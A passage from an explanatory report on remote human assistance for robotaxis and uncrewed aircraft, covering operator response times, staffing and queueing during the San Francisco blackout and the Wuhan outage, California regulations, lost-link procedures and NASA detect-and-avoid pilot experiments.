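| Zoox | Several US centres | 333 ms at worst | No |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not disclosed | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | No |
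| Nuro | US | 200 ms | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms typically, 500 ms at worst | No |

These latencies are difficult to compare because Waymo gives medians, May Mobility a typical range and Zoox a worst case. Direction also matters, as Motional's figures show, because the car has to send video while the operator may send back only a short instruction. Markey did not write to Baidu, the Chinese robotaxi company, so the inquiry has no comparable figures for it.

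All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Several said the information was commercially sensitive. Waymo tracks requests by city, time of day and mileage to plan its staffing, but says only that requests per mile have fallen materially over time.

Waymo was also the only company to say how many remote staff it has on duty. About 70 agents support more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, but the company's Event Response Team, which handles collisions and other complex events, is based entirely in the US.

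The number of agents on duty roughly limits how much help a trip can receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars make more than 400,000 paid trips and drive more than four million miles a week, so agents can spend at most about 106 seconds on an average trip, or 10.6 seconds per mile. If agents were busy half the time and each request took 20 seconds, they could handle about 2.6 requests per trip, though the actual number may be far lower. The cars may also send more requests than agents could handle, because they resolve most of them without an answer.

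Motional reports that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles, and that the share has since dropped to about 6 per cent. This drop does not show whether the total number of requests fell. If all other kinds of request stayed constant, the total would have fallen by about 89 per cent, but if they rose more than ninefold, it might not have fallen at all. A request rate per mile would show whether the vehicles now need help less often.

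The letters contain more detail about working hours. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's work 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Tesla's shifts typically include 7.5 hours of active work. Tired people tend to respond more slowly and make more mistakes, but without response times for each hour of a shift, outsiders cannot tell whether these different schedules affect how long a car waits.

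### How quickly operators understand a scene

An operator who connects to a stopped car has to perceive the relevant objects, understand how they relate to each other and predict what will happen next. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* takes these three levels from Mica Endsley's 1995 model of situation awareness. Each level depends on the one before it, so an operator who overlooks a pedestrian behind a van cannot predict that the pedestrian will step out.

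The companies could supply some of the best evidence on how long remote help takes. Waymo assesses its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional measures how long its agents take to connect and to resolve a request. Neither company published these times in its reply to Markey.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to timing the process. Up to three vehicles or drones approach the participant's own from random directions. In some conditions, vibration or other touch signals help participants locate them. After an audible alert, participants press a key when they feel confident, then report how many hazards there were, where they were and in what order they approached. The time between the alert and the key press measures how long participants take to understand the scene,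 and their reports are used to check that understanding.

However, the participants had no time limit, so some may have kept looking after they knew the answer. Counting approaching vehicles is also a narrower task than working out why a taxi has stopped beside a building site.

Other experiments begin after the operator has understood the scene. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), 18 people remotely drove a full-size vehicle around an obstacle course, once with each of three displays. The researchers recorded lap time, collisions and stopping accuracy, and asked participants about their workload. Thirteen of the 18 had little or no experience, so the results may not apply to professional operators. The measurements are useful for choosing a display for remote driving, but lap time excludes the seconds an operator spends making sense of an unfamiliar scene before the car moves.

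What the operator can see directly also matters. According to Shi and colleagues, SAE allows a "remote" driver to sit inside the vehicle, away from the driver's seat. The 2024 edition of BSI Flex 1887, British guidance on remote operation, places the remote driver outside. A working group on teleoperation adds that the person must have no direct view of the vehicle. Results from an operator who can look through the window would underestimate how long it takes to understand a scene through cameras.

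A slower answer can be safer. Suppose that operators who answer in five seconds are wrong 2 per cent of the time, while those who take 15 seconds are wrong 0.5 per cent of the time. If one wrong answer in 10,000 causes a crash, the extra ten seconds prevent 1.5 crashes per million requests. If the stopped car has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being hit each minute, those ten seconds also add about 0.17 crashes per million requests. In a lane ten times as dangerous, they add about 1.7, which outweighs the benefit. A single target for handling time would therefore rush operators in quiet places, where they could safely take a second look.

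### Answers that arrive too late

An operator's answer can be correct when given but wrong by the time it reaches the car. For example, an automated car may be waiting to turn across a road while an oncoming vehicle 100 metres away approaches at 50 km/h. The oncoming vehicle will arrive in 7.2 seconds, so if the turn takes four seconds, "go" is the right answer. But if the car starts to turn four seconds later, it will still be in the way when the other vehicle arrives.

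*LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a display that accounts for this delay. The car sends the operator a question, such as whether a gap is large enough for a left turn, with an overhead view of the scene. The operator chooses an answer such as "go" or "wait". The software overlays the view with a coloured map showing where a collision would be likely if the answer took effect after a certain delay. As the delay grows, the red areas spread and the green, safe areas shrink or move.

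To draw the map, the software predicts a range of possible positions for each nearby vehicle. For an action *a* and a total delay τ, it estimates

S(*a*, τ) = probability that the car does not overlap with another vehicle when the action takes effect.

The delay τ includes the operator's response time and the network transmission time. An action counts as safe if S(*a*, τ) is greater than 1 − λ, where λ is the collision risk that the designers accept. The software divides the road into a grid and colours each cell by the highest collision probability for any position of the car within it.

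Xie and colleagues tested the idea in the driving simulator CARLA. In the comparison condition, without LAVQA, the simulated operator judged the current scene as if the answer would take effect immediately. The researchers planned 100 runs for each combination of manoeuvre, delay and method. Each cell of the table gives the collision rate without LAVQA, then with it.

| Manoeuvre | 200 ms delay | 300 ms delay | 400 ms delay |
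|---|---|---|---|
| Merging across oncoming traffic | 100% → 16% | 100% → 37% | 100% → 66% |
| Right turn | 80.8% → 9.0% | 82.8% → 34.0% | 97.3% → 72.8% |
| Left turn | 46.0% → 12.0% | 49.0% → 16.3% | 53.8% → 37.1% |

The paper's headline result, a nearly ninefold reduction in collisions, comes from the right turn with a 200-millisecond delay. At 400 milliseconds, LAVQA reduced collisions by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5. The published reduction ratios for the left turn match the collision rates only if the 46 and 49 per cent figures are swapped, but this discrepancy hardly affects the overall pattern.

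In these tests, a rule replaced the human operator and withheld the manoeuvre if the estimated collision probability exceeded 0.3. That threshold is far too high for a real road and may explain some of the remaining crashes. The tests also did not measure whether people would understand the map or whether reading it would slow them down.

The simulated car was already moving when it needed the answer, and it followed a fixed path. Commercial robotaxis are supposed to avoid collisions by themselves, so their crash rate without the map should be much lower than in the comparison condition. The simulated delays were also far shorter than the seconds people need to answer. LAVQA's advantage had already shrunk considerably at a delay of 400 milliseconds, and after several seconds the map might show hardly any safe area.

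When a car has stopped, it may be better to ask the operator only about things that change slowly, such as whether a lane is closed or a parked truck will stay where it is. The car can then choose a gap in the traffic using its own current measurements, so the operator's answer would still be useful if it took ten seconds to arrive. If the operator has to judge the gap itself, the answer should expire after a second or two, and the car should stay where it is if the answer comes later.

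## Staffing for many halts at once

A stopped car can get an answer within seconds only if a remote operator is free. On an ordinary day, a company can do this with few operators because its cars need help at different times. A power cut or network failure can stop dozens or hundreds of cars within minutes, and the hold time then depends mainly on the queue for an operator.

### Why average demand misleads

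Suppose 800 cars each send one request per hour of driving, and an operator needs 30 seconds to answer each one. The cars send about 13 requests a minute, and 12 operators can answer 24. If the cars' problems are unrelated, more than 24 requests will arrive in only about one minute in 400. Months of records of this traffic would suggest that the company employs more operators than it needs.

When a power cut darkens every traffic light in a district, the cars' problems are no longer unrelated. Each car meets the same uncertainty at one junction after another, so the requests arrive together. During the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. That averages about 2.4 a minute, but the average hides the surge, because the company says requests did not markedly exceed their usual level until about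 5 p.m.

A waiting car can also hold up cars that need no help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis in pictures of the blackout were blocking others. If operators answer requests in order of arrival, they may release a car in the middle of a line, which still can't move, while the car at the front waits. Smith points out that operators may need to release particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. He also suspects that companies across the industry handle excess requests badly, making delays longer than a staff shortage alone would explain. He presents this as speculation about Waymo.

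### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to nearly a third of the city. The timeline below combines Waymo's filing to the state regulator with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments. PG&E's times come from Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site.

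| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's earliest record of dark traffic signals |
| 1:09 p.m. | PG&E's "significant outage" begins. It peaks two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation. They have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. City dispatchers start calling its hotline for emergency services. |
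| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual level. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo on its route delays it by 40 minutes. |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a building fire. A Waymo blocks one of their units, and a dispatcher is still on hold with the company at 5:53. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about automated vehicles. |

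Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Most crossings therefore caused no long hold, and the cars apparently coped well for several hours. The sun set shortly before 5 p.m., and darkness may have made the junctions harder to interpret, although Waymo does not mention this in its filing.

The hotline, a second queue, also failed. Dispatchers made 31 calls totalling 2 hours and 36 minutes, and the city says they spent most of that time on hold. One call took 53 minutes, while the other 30 averaged under three and a half minutes. The dispatchers had little time to spare, since 911 calls were about 40 per cent above the daily average. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo directly.

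A similar failure had occurred six months earlier, on 8 June 2025. According to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response. The company responded only after the mayor sent a text message.

Waymo's representatives apologised at a city hearing in March 2026, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. They said the company had not suspended the service sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars have more context and send fewer requests.

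### Where Waymo and the city differ

Waymo said in its filing that the first hours were largely trouble-free, but the fire department recorded an obstruction at about 2:20 p.m. Both could be right, because Waymo was describing how its cars handled dark traffic signals, and a car can block a fire engine for other reasons.

The accounts of the evening are harder to reconcile. Waymo said publicly that pausing the service ensured its cars did not add to congestion or obstruct emergency vehicles during the peak of the recovery. But the city received the most reports in the two hours after the suspension. Some of these reports may concern cars that had stopped earlier. Suspending the service prevents new trips but does not release cars that are already waiting, and cars driving back to a depot still have to cross dark junctions.

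SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote in its summary of the hearing that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused stops with cars. Waymo reported 1,593 stops, and only 829 of its cars drove in the area during those 11 hours, an average of 1.9 stops per car. Some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion.

Waymo says that more than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that staff retrieved the rest by hand. A company spokesperson told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two. City records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car. The city considers its figures undercounts because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork.

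The most useful missing figure is how long the cars stood. At two minutes or more per stop, the total was at least 53 vehicle-hours. An average of ten minutes would bring it to about 266. Waymo initially withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company later published that number but declined to tell the hearing how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

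### A queue of 800 cars and 12 operators

Nobody outside Waymo can reconstruct the actual queue without those durations, but an example with assumed figures can show how quickly one forms. If the same 12 operators serve the same 800 cars and each answer takes an operator 30 seconds, the operators can give at most 1,440 answers an hour.

Queueing theorists call this a closed queue, because the number of cars is fixed and a car that is waiting sends no further questions. Once the operators are always busy, the fleet settles at the point where the moving cars send exactly as many questions as the operators can answer:

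cars moving = 1,440 ÷ questions per driving hour

average hold = cars waiting ÷ 1,440 per hour.

At ten questions per driving hour, only 144 cars are moving at any moment. The other 656 are waiting, and the average wait is about 27 minutes (656 cars ÷ 1,440 questions per hour).

| Questions per driving hour | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Average hold | Operators busy if no car had to queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
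| 1 | 793 | 7 | 30 s | 7 |
| 2 | 720 | 80 | 3 min 20 s | 13 |
| 5 | 288 | 512 | 21 min 20 s | 32 |
| 10 | 144 | 656 | 27 min 20 s | 62 |

The last column assumes unlimited staff. At ten questions an hour, a car drives for an average of six minutes and then waits 30 seconds for an answer, so it spends 0.5 ÷ 6.5, or 7.7 per cent, of its time with an operator. A fleet of 800 cars would keep about 62 operators busy. Because questions arrive irregularly, the company would need perhaps 75 to 80 operators to make queues rare.

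At one question an hour, less than 1 per cent of the fleet is waiting and the operators are busy just over half the time. The queue starts to grow at about 1.8 questions an hour. A company that watches only its average hold would see almost no change until demand was close to that rate.

The collapse is also fast. If the rate suddenly rises from one question an hour to ten, about 100 cars are waiting after one minute, 370 after five and 530 after ten. Even if the rate drops back to one as soon as the power returns, the operators need about 40 minutes to clear the backlog. Such a backlog may help explain why reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo suspended its service.

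The example ignores blocking, so real cars would probably do worse. If every tenth waiting car blocks one that needs no help, 65 of the 144 moving cars would also stop. The blocked cars would send no questions while stopped, which would ease the queue a little, but some might request help just because the car in front was not moving.

In this example, Waymo's roughly 70 agents could have met San Francisco's demand only by neglecting other cities. San Francisco's cars would keep about 62 agents busy, and the 2,200 cars elsewhere would need about 18 more, even at one question per driving hour.

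### When more operators would not help

On 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads across Wuhan, China. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the first reports to police at 8:57 p.m. The police attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction" that affected more than 100 cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Some had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

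FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the service's later restart, quotes an account of one passenger whose screen said staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, and the passenger pressed the emergency button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund, but evidently could not restart the car. Other passengers spent nearly two hours in their cars, according to local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

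The cause is still uncertain. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article written 100 days after the event, reports several rear-end collisions and says the cars stopped wherever they were because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. This explanation fits what the agent told the passenger, but Baidu had published neither a cause nor details of its corrections when FintecDaily reported on the restart in September. Service had resumed in August, but only in a few suburban districts.

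If the network explanation is right, 1,000 extra operators would have made no difference, because their answers could not have reached the cars. The speed of clearing the cars would then have depended on field crews. If 20 crews each needed half an hour per car, the last of 100 cars would stand for two and a half hours. A draft Chinese standard completed in June addresses the cause of such delays. According to 凤凰网, it would require a car to handle the situation with its on-board system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

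A different shortage arose in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when crowds leaving a fireworks show caused severe congestion that unplanned road closures made worse. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) reports around a dozen trapped Waymo vehicles. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens, which may include cars that were only stuck in general traffic. Some of the Waymos ran out of battery power and had to be towed.

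A stopped car's computers, sensors and air conditioning still use power. If they draw 3 kW and the battery has 10 kWh left, the battery will be flat in 3 hours and 20 minutes. The car then needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic.

One part of the jam did resemble the blackout. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that a line of other robotaxis stood behind a disabled Waymo near the Presidio, a large park, instead of driving around it. Human drivers behind them slowly realised the line was not moving and overtook it. An operator who could see the whole line might have cleared most of it with one instruction.

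### Comparing the remedies

The table gives the change needed for the 12 operators to just keep up with the example's fleet at ten questions per driving hour. For reserve staff, it instead gives the size of the larger team needed. A real company would need some margin beyond these figures.

| Remedy | Change needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve staff | From 12 operators to 62 | Expensive, or slow to arrive |
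| One answer for many cars | Just over five cars released per answer | One mistake affects all of them |
| Fewer confirmations | From 10 questions per driving hour to 1.8 | More decisions without a human check |
| Early withdrawal | From 800 cars to about 156 | Passengers lose their rides |
| Priority by location | None, because the queue stays the same length | Other cars wait longer |

Keeping 50 extra operators on duty around the clock would take 438,000 paid hours a year, nearly all of them idle. Using trained employees from other jobs would be much cheaper, but they would have to start quickly. If 50 people joined the 12 operators after 15 minutes, about 600 cars would already be waiting, and it would take another 15 minutes or so to get 700 of the 800 moving. At the hearing, a Waymo product director said the company could increase remote assistance as demand changed. A colleague could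 not say how many staff the company had added for surges, KQED reports.

One answer can serve many cars when they halt for the same reason. If a power cut darkens the traffic signals in a district, one operator or a report from the electricity company can confirm the outage for every car there, but each car still has to check for pedestrians and traffic itself. Waymo seems to divide the work this way when it marks blackout regions. A wrong mark, such as one left in place after the power returns, misleads every car in the region at once.

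Sending fewer confirmation requests is the cheapest remedy, and the 7,000 crossings offer some support for it. If none of them led to a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as 3 in 7,000, or about 1 in 2,300. Operators confirmed some of those crossings, so they don't cleanly test the software on its own. Waymo could test it by comparing the software's planned actions with the operators' answers. If operators almost never changed the car's decision, the confirmations added delay and very little safety.

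Withdrawing cars early reduces service less than one might expect. In the example, 12 operators can keep 144 cars moving at ten questions an hour, whether the fleet has 800 cars or 156. The extra 644 cars add no transport and just stand in the road. But the company has to recall them before the queue forms, because a car that is waiting for an answer cannot drive home. Five minutes would be too long to wait in the example, and in San Francisco about 55 minutes passed between the rise in requests and the suspension.

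Giving priority to cars in dangerous or obstructive places can prevent much of the harm, though it does not shorten the average hold. If one request in ten comes from such a car and operators answer it first, that car waits about 30 seconds instead of 27 minutes, while the others wait about 30 minutes. The longer wait for the others seems well justified when one of the priority cars is blocking an ambulance. Prioritising requires software that can recognise an obstruction and operators who can still move the car. SFCTA reports that Waymo has created a triage system for operational problems, but does not say how the system ranks them.

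Designers can also reduce the harm by choosing where the car waits. Waiting at the kerb would have left the junctions clearer in December, at least while there was space. Smith thinks Level 3 may be a more accurate label than Level 4 for a car that waits for help by pausing in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

A sensible company would combine these measures, starting with the shared answer and an early recall, because both work within minutes and don't require finding dozens of operators. Reserve staff would still be useful for smaller surges. Cars would also still need an on-board system that can get them out of a traffic lane when the network fails.

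### California's rules on answering emergency services

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for automated vehicles that also implement a 2024 state law, AB 1777. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials may also close an area to automated vehicles, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. These provisions have been in force since 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

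The 30-second rule should be fairly easy to meet. San Francisco dispatchers made 31 calls over about five hours. Even including time on hold, these would have occupied one person for only about half of that period. Three people who did nothing else could have answered nearly all of them immediately, unless police officers and firefighters made many more. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed the hotline. This suggests that the two services shared staff or procedures, which Waymo could separate at little cost.

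Even when staff answer promptly, the car may stay where it is. In the ambulance case, the first call to the hotline was at 5:28 p.m., and at 5:55 staff were still trying to find out when a field team would arrive. The two-minute rule limits how long the company may take to send the instruction, but not how long the cars may take to leave. A car that is waiting in a queue for remote assistance, or has lost its connection, may be unable to carry out the instruction.

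The DMV's announcement lists licensing, permit and training standards for remote staff but no maximum time for answering a car's own request. Waymo had opposed a fixed response time for a related service, passenger support, arguing that staffing needs change as the fleet grows and the software improves. The argument has some merit, since a fixed ratio of operators to cars would soon be out of date. A performance test would avoid this problem, because the regulator could specify a simulated blackout and require the company to keep its longest holds below a limit, however it chose to do so. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

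San Francisco has asked for emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and for joint exercises to test them. The new rules let the DMV restrict the number of cars a company runs when public safety requires it, which gives the DMV a way to tie fleet size to emergency planning. The rules also require companies to report immobilised vehicles. If those reports include durations and the city can see them, planners could replace the assumed figures in a queue calculation with real ones. SFMTA says Waymo's confidentiality claims have so far kept the details of earlier stoppages from the city.

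## Holding an uncrewed aircraft when its pilot does not answer

Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan apparently stopped when they lost contact with the company. An uncrewed aeroplane that loses its link to the pilot has to keep flying, so its operator must decide before take-off where it will go, how long it will wait and how the flight will end. Even when the link works, a pilot on the ground may respond too late to avoid another aircraft.

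### From a lost link to a landing

Operators store a lost-link procedure in the aircraft's flight computer with the flight plan. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a flight-training page, says the procedure should include at least a route, places to circle, altitudes, communication instructions, and points where the aircraft can end its flight if nobody can recover it.

The table follows an aeroplane that has fuel for five hours when its link fails. All the times are assumed.

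| Step | What the aircraft does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the loss | Measures the time since the last valid message | 10 seconds |
| Wait for reconnection | Stays on its planned route and keeps trying the link | 2 minutes |
| Fly the stored route | Goes to a chosen point at a chosen height | 20 minutes |
| Circle | Waits there for the link to return | At most 2 h 53 min |
| Leave and land | Flies to its base or another landing site | 60 minutes |
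| Reserve | Keeps fuel for delays and headwinds | 45 minutes |

The aircraft can circle for whatever time remains after the other steps. An operator can set a shorter limit, and in busy airspace probably should. The detection timer should be long enough that brief interruptions don't trigger the procedure, but short enough that the aircraft doesn't fly on for kilometres with nobody in control.

*A Further Study into Interactions Between Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems and ATC* (2024), a paper from the international controllers' federation, IFATCA, lists five responses to a lost link that the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has operators consider. The aircraft can continue its flight plan, land at the nearest suitable designated site, return directly to its departure point, climb to regain the signal, or terminate the flight, for instance by deliberately coming down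 in an empty area. Continuing is the easiest response for controllers to predict, because they already have the flight plan. Climbing may restore the link soonest, but it can take the aircraft through heights other traffic is using.

Some uncrewed aircraft also carry a radio that relays speech between the pilot and air traffic control over the control link. If that link fails, the pilot loses this voice channel too and must reach the controller another way, such as by telephone.

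A stored procedure is useful only if the aircraft can carry it out. In April 2006, the pilot of a US border-patrol Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, accidentally cut off the engine's fuel while switching control consoles. According to the NTSB, the crew then shut down the link so that the aircraft would climb and fly its lost-link route. Without engine power, it kept descending and crashed. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link on a test flight in Maryland and did not follow its programmed return, which the Navy blamed on a software fault. The helicopter entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control.

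### How long a drone can hover

A hovering drone has much less time than the aeroplane in the table. Suppose a delivery drone with a 500 Wh battery loses its link 6 km from base, with 300 Wh left. It uses 600 W to hover and 540 W to fly at 15 m/s. The flight back takes 400 seconds in still air and needs 60 Wh. Landing takes another 15 Wh, and the operator keeps 100 Wh in reserve. The longest hold is

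(300 − 60 − 15 − 100) Wh ÷ 600 W = 0.208 hours, or 12.5 minutes.

A headwind slows the flight back, so the drone needs more energy to cover the same distance.

| Wind against the drone | Landing site | Energy to get there | Longest hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base, 6 km | 60 Wh | 12.5 min |
| 5 m/s | Base, 6 km | 90 Wh | 9.5 min |
| 10 m/s | Base, 6 km | 180 Wh | 30 s |
| None | Alternative site, 2 km | 20 Wh | 16.5 min |
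| 10 m/s | Alternative site, 2 km | 60 Wh | 12.5 min |

A fixed timer can therefore strand the drone. A 12-minute timer looks safe if the air is still when the link fails, but if a 10 m/s headwind is blowing when the timer ends, the drone has 180 Wh left and needs 195 Wh to reach its base and land. Even if it used its whole reserve, it would arrive above the base with no energy left to land. The software should recalculate the limit as the wind changes, and the operator should provide landing sites closer than the base. In this example, a site 2 km away would help the drone more in a strong wind than another 100 Wh of battery.

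### How fast remote pilots respond to traffic

A remote pilot cannot look out of the window for other aircraft, so they rely on a *detect-and-avoid system* of sensors, software that predicts conflicts and a traffic display. The system helps the pilot stay *well clear*, meaning far enough from other aircraft to avoid creating a collision hazard. After an alert, the pilot has to choose a manoeuvre, normally get a controller's approval, and send the command to the aircraft.

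NASA researchers timed these steps in a series of simulator experiments. In one, reported in *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* by Fern, Rorie and colleagues, 12 military pilots flew a simulated Reaper, a large propeller-driven drone, through civil airspace in California. Each pilot used four displays. Two showed only traffic and alerts, while the other two also suggested a manoeuvre and let the pilot test alternatives. Pilots took an average of 42 seconds to send their final command with the basic displays and 34 seconds with the advanced ones. (The paper's text gives the difference as about 14 seconds, which does not match its averages.) Showing the traffic on a separate screen instead of the main map made no significant difference.

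The alert came 70 seconds before the aircraft would no longer be well clear, so if the pilot took 42 seconds, the aircraft had 28 seconds left to move away. Pilots started entering a manoeuvre after 19 seconds on average and contacted the controller after 29.

A later experiment with 16 pilots split the alert into two stages. A yellow "corrective" alert appeared up to 75 seconds before the predicted loss of well clear and meant the pilot had time to consult the controller. At 25 seconds a red warning replaced it, which meant the pilot had to manoeuvre immediately. Fern (2016), in *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability*, reports average response times of 18 to 27 seconds for corrective alerts and 8 to 10 seconds for warnings, depending on the display. Pilots obtained approval before manoeuvring in 65 per cent of corrective cases and 23 per cent of warnings.

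Pilots using the same display took 9 to 17 seconds longer to respond to a corrective alert than to a warning. Consulting the controller probably accounts for only part of the difference, because pilots also spent time testing manoeuvres on the screen.

An earlier version of the system had a single alert for any conflict up to about 70 seconds away. Pilots responded to it in 10 to 16 seconds on average, faster than pilots responded to corrective alerts in the later experiment. Yet slow responses caused 79 per cent of the losses of well clear attributable to pilots, compared with 13 per cent in the later experiment. The single alert did not show how urgent a conflict was. With 15 seconds or less remaining, pilots waited for approval in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent with the two-stage alert. The displays also differed between the experiments, so the alerts may not explain all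 of the improvement.

Monk, Fern and colleagues (2018) tested the warning more directly in *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance*. They divided 15 pilots into three groups, each with a different form of alert. The table covers conflicts that first appeared 15 or 25 seconds before the loss of well clear.

| Alert | Average time to first command | Contacted controller first | Lost well clear |
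|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow caution only | 12.6 s | 76% | 47.1% |
| Caution with a spoken warning | 8.9 s | 42% | 40.8% |
| Spoken warning and red symbol | 8.1 s | 12% | 15.5% |

Contacting the controller too late caused 60 of the roughly 80 losses. The groups were small, however, and individual habits affected the results. Two pilots who heard only the spoken warning each had one poor session in which they kept trying to avoid conflicts by climbing or descending. The simulated Reaper climbed at 1,000 feet per minute, so a change of 450 feet took 27 seconds, which was more time than they had.

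With the full warning, pilots began entering a command after about three seconds, close to the average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found for drivers. They took another five seconds to complete it. A louder alarm could save little of this time, but a better control interface might save several seconds. In the earlier experiment that Fern describes, displays that loaded a suggested manoeuvre into the controls cut the entry time from about eight seconds to between two and three.

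### From response times to alert thresholds

DO-365, a 2017 standard from the US standards body RTCA, defines well clear numerically. An uncrewed aircraft is no longer well clear of another if three conditions hold together. The two are on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, their heights differ by less than 450 feet, and a quantity called modified tau is below 35 seconds. Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016), in *Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, describe modified tau as an approximation of the time until the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart:

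τ = (*r*² − *D*²) ÷ (*r* × *v*)

Here *r* is the distance between the two aircraft, *v* is the speed at which that distance shrinks, and *D* is 4,000 feet. If they approach head-on at a combined 300 knots, modified tau reaches 35 seconds when they are about 3.1 nautical miles apart. A warning 25 seconds earlier comes at about 5.1 nautical miles, so the sensors must detect the other aircraft at least that far away.

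The pilot's response uses up part of those 25 seconds:

time left for the aircraft = alert time − pilot's response time.

A ten-second response leaves 15 seconds, enough for a 45-degree turn at 3 degrees per second. A pilot who first spends 15 seconds talking to a controller has no time left to turn. The warning therefore calls for immediate action, while the corrective alert has to come early enough for the pilot to talk to the controller first. Fern notes that with even earlier alerts, pilots would make more manoeuvres that turn out to be unnecessary. NASA's later tests gave pilots at most 55 seconds, down from 75.

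The experiment with 16 pilots gives some support for a threshold of about 25 seconds. When pilots had more than 20 seconds, the share of conflicts that ended in a loss of well clear depended little on the exact time. With less than 20 seconds, 40 of 75 conflicts ended in a loss. Most of these losses happened because the other aircraft changed course late, so the count does not measure how often pilots fail. None of the losses in the experiment became a near mid-air collision.

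Pilots lost well clear in about 5 per cent of conflicts when coloured bands on their display marked the headings and heights to avoid, compared with just under 20 per cent when they saw only traffic and alerts. Mueller and colleagues also fitted curves to the individual response times, so that large computer simulations can include slow pilots as well as average ones. Such simulations can estimate a system's *risk ratio*, the number of separation violations with the system divided by the number without it.

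Controllers and standards writers disagree about whether a remote pilot may manoeuvre to stay well clear without a controller's clearance in the final seconds. IFATCA's policy forbids it. Under RTCA's standard, pilots should coordinate "as time allows" and may deviate without clearance if there is no time. The NASA results favour RTCA's approach for urgent conflicts, although the simulated controllers had no other emergencies and, at least in the 16-pilot experiment, had instructions not to refuse a request.

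Real operations may also be harder for the pilots. *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018) reports that NASA's early research assumed each pilot controlled no more than one aircraft. *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018) reports that pilots responded more slowly near airports than in cruise and failed to stay well clear of other aircraft more often. While the link is down, the pilot cannot respond to alerts, so the aircraft needs automatic collision avoidance or controllers must keep other traffic away from it.

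### What a circling aircraft costs other traffic

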